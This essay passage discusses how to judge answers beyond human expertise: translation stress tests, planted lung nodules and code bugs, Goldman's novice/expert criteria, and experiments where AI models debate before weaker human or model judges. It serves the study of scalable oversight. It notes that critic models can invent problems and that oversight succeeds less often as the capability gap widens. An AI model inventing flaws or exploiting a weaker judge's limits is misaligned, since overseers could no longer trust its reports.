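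A rule checks only for the failure its author thought of. A Czech translation that avoided "sestra" but changed the 100 metres to 100 kilometres would pass the nurse rule. A rule can also reject a good answer that its author didn't foresee, as a software test can. The benchmark includes only examples that at least eight of ten leading systems failed. Zouhar and colleagues describe it as a stress test because its scores don't show how well a system translates ordinary text.

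The benchmark can't show that a machine translates better than the people who contributed to it, either. Their own translations pass by construction, so a perfect score shows only that the machine matched them on the points they chose to test. The method is better suited to exposing false claims of superhuman translation, because one clear failure on an easy-looking sentence is hard to explain away.

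### Questions built around an answer

The tester can also choose the answer first and build the question from it, as Xu and colleagues did with their pictures of coloured shapes. For example, a hospital could add a computer-generated nodule to a scan of a healthy lung and see whether a program finds it. The tester knows where the nodule is without seeing it, so it can be too faint for any radiologist to detect. Radiologists can take the same test, and the program gets credit for finding nodules they miss. The test can therefore measure ability beyond the human level, unlike one scored against radiologists' readings.

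For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers used this material to train a model that criticises code, and it caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites the study as evidence that such criticism helps people find flaws, but notes that the critics can also invent problems.

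It is hard to know whether planted cases resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues also tested their model on mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself. This is a sensible check, but people had found those mistakes, so both tests could lack the kinds of bug that reviewers never notice. People are also unlikely to plant a kind of bug they don't understand.

Software engineers have long planted bugs in programs to estimate how many real ones remain, but the estimate depends on how closely the planted bugs resemble the real ones. Suppose a tester plants 100 bugs, and a reviewer finds 80 of them along with 40 real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found 80% of the real bugs, so there were 50 and 10 are left. But the results would be the same if the real bugs were harder to find and the reviewer had found only half of them, in which case there were 80 and 40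 are left.

When simulated nodules are added to scans, a program might detect traces of the editing, such as a slight blur around the nodule. A tester can check for this by using the same software to add harmless spots to other scans. If the program flags those as well, it is probably responding to the editing. The simulated nodules might also look the way radiologists expect nodules to look, which is harder to rule out. The test would then omit the unusual nodules, where a better reader would have the greatest advantage.

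### How a novice can choose between experts

Sometimes the judge has only two experts who disagree, with no rule or planted answer to check them against. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably trust one more than the other without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and other experts' opinions of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

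A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks the more complete answers are some evidence of greater expertise, though not conclusive. He warns that quick, smooth answers may just come from practice in debating.

Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to assert a claim if it is true as if it is false. Hearing the claim from one such expert multiplies the odds that it is true by four, and hearing it from two independent ones multiplies them by 16. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the multiplier stays at four, however many such followers there are. Goldman shows that even a follower who only sometimes repeats the first expert adds nothing if the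 follower is equally likely to do so whether the claim is true or false. The agreement of several AI models that learned from much the same text may therefore be little better evidence than one model's answer.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because some questions that only an expert can answer today will be easy for anyone to answer later. Few people could have worked out in 2001 whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. If someone is repeatedly right about such things, a novice can infer that the person knows something, without understanding how they know it. As with short-term forecasts, the novice then has to assume that the skill carries over to questions nobody can check.

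Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that these criteria are sound but that novices can't apply them well enough to escape their dependence on trust. A well-prepared industry spokesman can easily look better in an argument than a scientist. Judging whether a consensus is independent enough requires knowing how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another, which takes expertise. Levy concludes that people can use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but that the criteria seldom help someone who is at a loss or already trusts the wrong people.

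### Debate in front of a weaker judge

Researchers have tested a version of Goldman's first kind of evidence with AI. In a proposal from 2018, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Each debater is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge needs only to follow the argument. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

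Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a similar experiment with claims about COVID-19. The table gives the share of correct judgments, including those from an analysis in which Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes, giving more weight to the confident ones:

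| Judges and type of help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology, debate with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, debate, judges with mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| COVID-19, single adviser, judges with mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% |

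Guessing could account for about half of the gain from 41.3% to 57.6%, because people who ignored the debate and picked one of the two answers at random would have scored about 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges, so chance alone could move the final figure by about 10 points either way. The people with a single adviser started at 51.3%, so guessing would not have improved their score. The weighted votes and the COVID-19 results are harder to explain this way, and in both experiments the single adviser either did not help or did harm.

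Results were mixed when language models acted as judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues may have found part of the reason. They had stronger models solve programming problems and visual puzzles, and weaker models judge whether the solutions were right. In the debates, a second strong model could agree with the solution or criticise it. They scored the judges by F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions. For three of the five pairs of models in the main tests, judges scored about 14 to 16 points higher with debate than when they heard only from the model that proposed the solution. Debate made almost no difference for the other two pairs.

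Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because there were only five critic-judge pairs. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Nearly all of the improvement came from a single criticism, and later rounds had no measurable effect.

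Elasky and colleagues could tell when the judges were right because the programming problems had test cases and the puzzles had known solutions. All these experiments need some such way to check the judge. Someone who relies on debate for a question without a known answer has to assume that the judge will do as well there, and that assumption becomes less safe as the debaters improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with other ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the gap widened.
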